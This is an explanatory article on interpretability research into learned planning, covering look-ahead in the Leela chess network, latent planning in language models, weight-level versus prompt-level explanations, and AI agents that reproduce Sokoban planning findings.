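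This network's layout also matches the board, because the transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Jenner and colleagues also knew what to look for, since people have long written chess programs that look ahead. From 900,000 puzzles with a known best line of play, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations for h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

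The researchers found three kinds of evidence for this:

- They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the less obviously relevant squares was, on average, like a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.
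- One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

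These results show that Leela uses information about a future move in positions where looking ahead is useful, but not how it finds that move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two lines. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. Cruz also found signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. He concluded that Leela considers several lines, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

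The mechanism also varied with the type of position. One attention head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it did not. The patterns became clear only after Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. A full account of Leela would probably be much longer than one of the Sokoban network, which uses the same extension kernels everywhere on the board. All of Cruz's experiments took two days on a consumer graphics card, so computing power was not the obstacle.

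### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues reasonably used only puzzles that Leela solved, since it is hard to look for a future move without knowing which line the network might be evaluating. This left out positions where Leela looks ahead correctly but still plays the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 such positions.

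In the "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer of Leela preferred the correct move but the last layer did not. The researchers found these puzzles by passing each layer's activations through the part of the network that chooses the final move, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. The earlier tests gave similar results on these puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

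The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and 87.3 per cent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers increasingly favour safe positions, which is sensible in most games. When they steered the network away from this preference, it played the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

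A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in these positions. Garriga-Alonso thinks most trained networks are likely to contain other mechanisms alongside a planner, such as a simple tendency to go right, and that the Sokoban agent may have some too.

### Planning ahead in text

A language model has no board and produces text one token at a time, so when it starts a sentence, the text does not yet have a position for a later word the model may be planning. If the model does plan that word, it has to store the plan somewhere else.

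In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for such plans in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define planning as having an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept and also shapes the preceding text to fit it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In models that planned, Hanna and Ameisen found features that represented the later word and caused the model to choose "an".

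This resembles the corridor test in Sokoban, where writing an arrow at the entrance made the agent change an earlier push. But the definition is less demanding than Bush and colleagues', because the plan can be a single intended word and the model does not have to evaluate its consequences.

Planning on the simple tasks increased with model size, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had only the beginnings of a planning mechanism. When completing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The smaller Qwen models are easier to analyze, but they are less useful as stand-ins for large ones because they plan less.

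*Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines where in the text a model holds its plan and whether the plan moves. It distinguishes positions where a probe can read the plan from positions where replacing the activations changes the output. It cites 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, that found evidence that the plan moves to the newline token at the end of a line. In Sokoban, the network's layout suggested where to look for the plan, but in text researchers first have to find the positions that hold it.

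### An explanation of one prompt and an explanation of the weights

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) is the most extensive study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that its many explanations would together form a larger diagram than their account of the Sokoban agent. But they point out that each explanation is local, describing what causes what on a particular prompt. A weight-level explanation, by contrast, is meant to apply to every input.

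The two-unit robot controller from the discussion of proofs shows the difference. Its output was

s = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x)

where x is the distance to the wall, and the robot drives forward if s is positive. Suppose a researcher studies it only at x = 3. The first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so removing the second unit changes nothing. The researcher could correctly conclude that the first unit alone makes the robot drive forward at this distance.

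At x = 1.2, the units give 0.2 and 0.8, so s is −0.6 and the robot turns. Without the second unit, s would be 0.2 and the robot would drive towards the wall. The experiment at 3 metres was a sound causal intervention, but it did not reveal the second unit's effect at this distance. Reading the weights shows what both units do at every distance.

A formula with two units is easy to read, whereas the existing explanations of large networks cover much less of how the weights work.

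| Network | Parameters | What researchers can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | 1.28 million | Much of the planning algorithm, from the weights |
| Leela's move-proposing network | 109 million | That it uses future moves, and some of the attention heads involved |
| Largest Qwen-3 model studied | 14 billion | Features for planned words on simple tasks |

The evidence about Leela comes from thousands of puzzles, so it covers more than one position, but it does not explain how the network's weights produce its behavior. An unusual component of Leela adjusts the attention scores using information from the whole board. Jenner and colleagues worked with the resulting scores and did not try to explain how the network computes them, which they expected to be much harder.

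Image networks show the same gap between identifying parts and explaining how they work together. Taufeeque and colleagues note that earlier researchers thoroughly labelled the features of the image classifier InceptionV1, but explained only a small part of the network in terms of its weights.

### AI agents that repeat the planning research

If labour is the main obstacle, AI systems might be able to do some of the work. Du and Chung used the Sokoban research as one of their tests in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). They gave AI agents the main question of Bush and colleagues' paper, which was whether agents trained without a model of the world form internal plans, and how those plans guide their behaviour. The AI agents were given the game and a trained network, but not the paper's findings or access to the web.

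Six agents, based on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, worked in Station, a software environment that resembles a small research community. They chose their own research directions, ran experiments, and wrote papers for one another. Another agent then combined their findings into a single report. Before the runs, Du and Chung had divided the original results into 11 findings. A finding counted only if the report stated it and supported it with evidence.

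| Type of finding | Number | Examples | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | Small probes on individual squares predict movements several steps ahead | 99.1% |
| How plans form | 4 | Plans improve from tick to tick, and several partial plans can grow at once | 63.9% |
| Interventions | 3 | Writing a probe's vector into the activations changes the plan | 60.5% |

Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They missed the result that plans grow both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They could generally find the right concepts, but had more trouble using them to control the network or explain how it forms plans.

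Two other automated research systems had the same question and materials, and on average at least as much time for experiments, but recovered only 6.1 to 19.2 per cent of the findings. Guessing the right concept evidently matters for automated researchers too. According to Du and Chung, the systems' records suggest that they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which hindered the rest of their work.

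In Station, one agent supervised the others and held them to a chosen direction for a minimum period, and all agents had to review their own progress regularly. Without these two rules, the share of recovered findings fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, with a pronounced drop in findings about interventions.

An AI model did the scoring, but the scores seem reliable. One of the original paper's authors assessed six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgments. This scoring gives no credit for good ideas that were not in the original paper, so Du and Chung asked one of that paper's authors to rate 24 other research proposals from the agents. Three quarters received only 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

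There are several reasons not to read too much into the result:

- Chung co-wrote both the original planning paper and the Station paper, although Du and Chung fixed the list of findings in advance.
- Some of the AI models may have seen the original paper in training. Du and Chung reply that the other systems, and the models when asked directly, failed to recover most of the findings.
- People had already chosen a network that plans, and the research question told the agents to look for plans. In a new network, deciding what to look for would be part of the work.
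- The 11 findings come from the work with probes. The test did not ask the agents to recover the extension kernels or any other part of the algorithm in the weights.

### Optimism and doubt about scaling

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude optimistically in their 2026 slides that interpretability "can identify fairly complicated algorithms", and they suggest their Sokoban network as a possible test case for automated interpretability. In the accompanying paper, they say they know of no other network of this complexity that has been described in so much detail. They also argue that research on language models has examined larger networks but explained simpler algorithms, which would make their work progress even though their network is small.

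Others involved in this research are more cautious about what it will achieve. In a blog post with the same title as the chess paper, Jenner called the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Du and Chung, who have the most direct evidence on automation, still see a substantial gap between AI agents and human researchers. They report that the findings the agents missed often require sustained effort to build on earlier discoveries. The weight-level account of the Sokoban agent required this kind of effort, building on several years of behavioural tests and probes.

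The optimists have shown that people can largely understand at least one learned planner, but their method relied on the planner's memory being laid out like the board and on concepts that people could guess. Leela has the same advantages, but its algorithm is still unknown. Language models have neither a board nor an obvious list of concepts, so more work alone may not be enough to interpret them.

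A useful next test would be to give AI agents the Sokoban weights and ask them to explain how the plans form. Researchers could check the explanation against the known kernels. For a large language model, they would have no such reference, so they would have to judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs.
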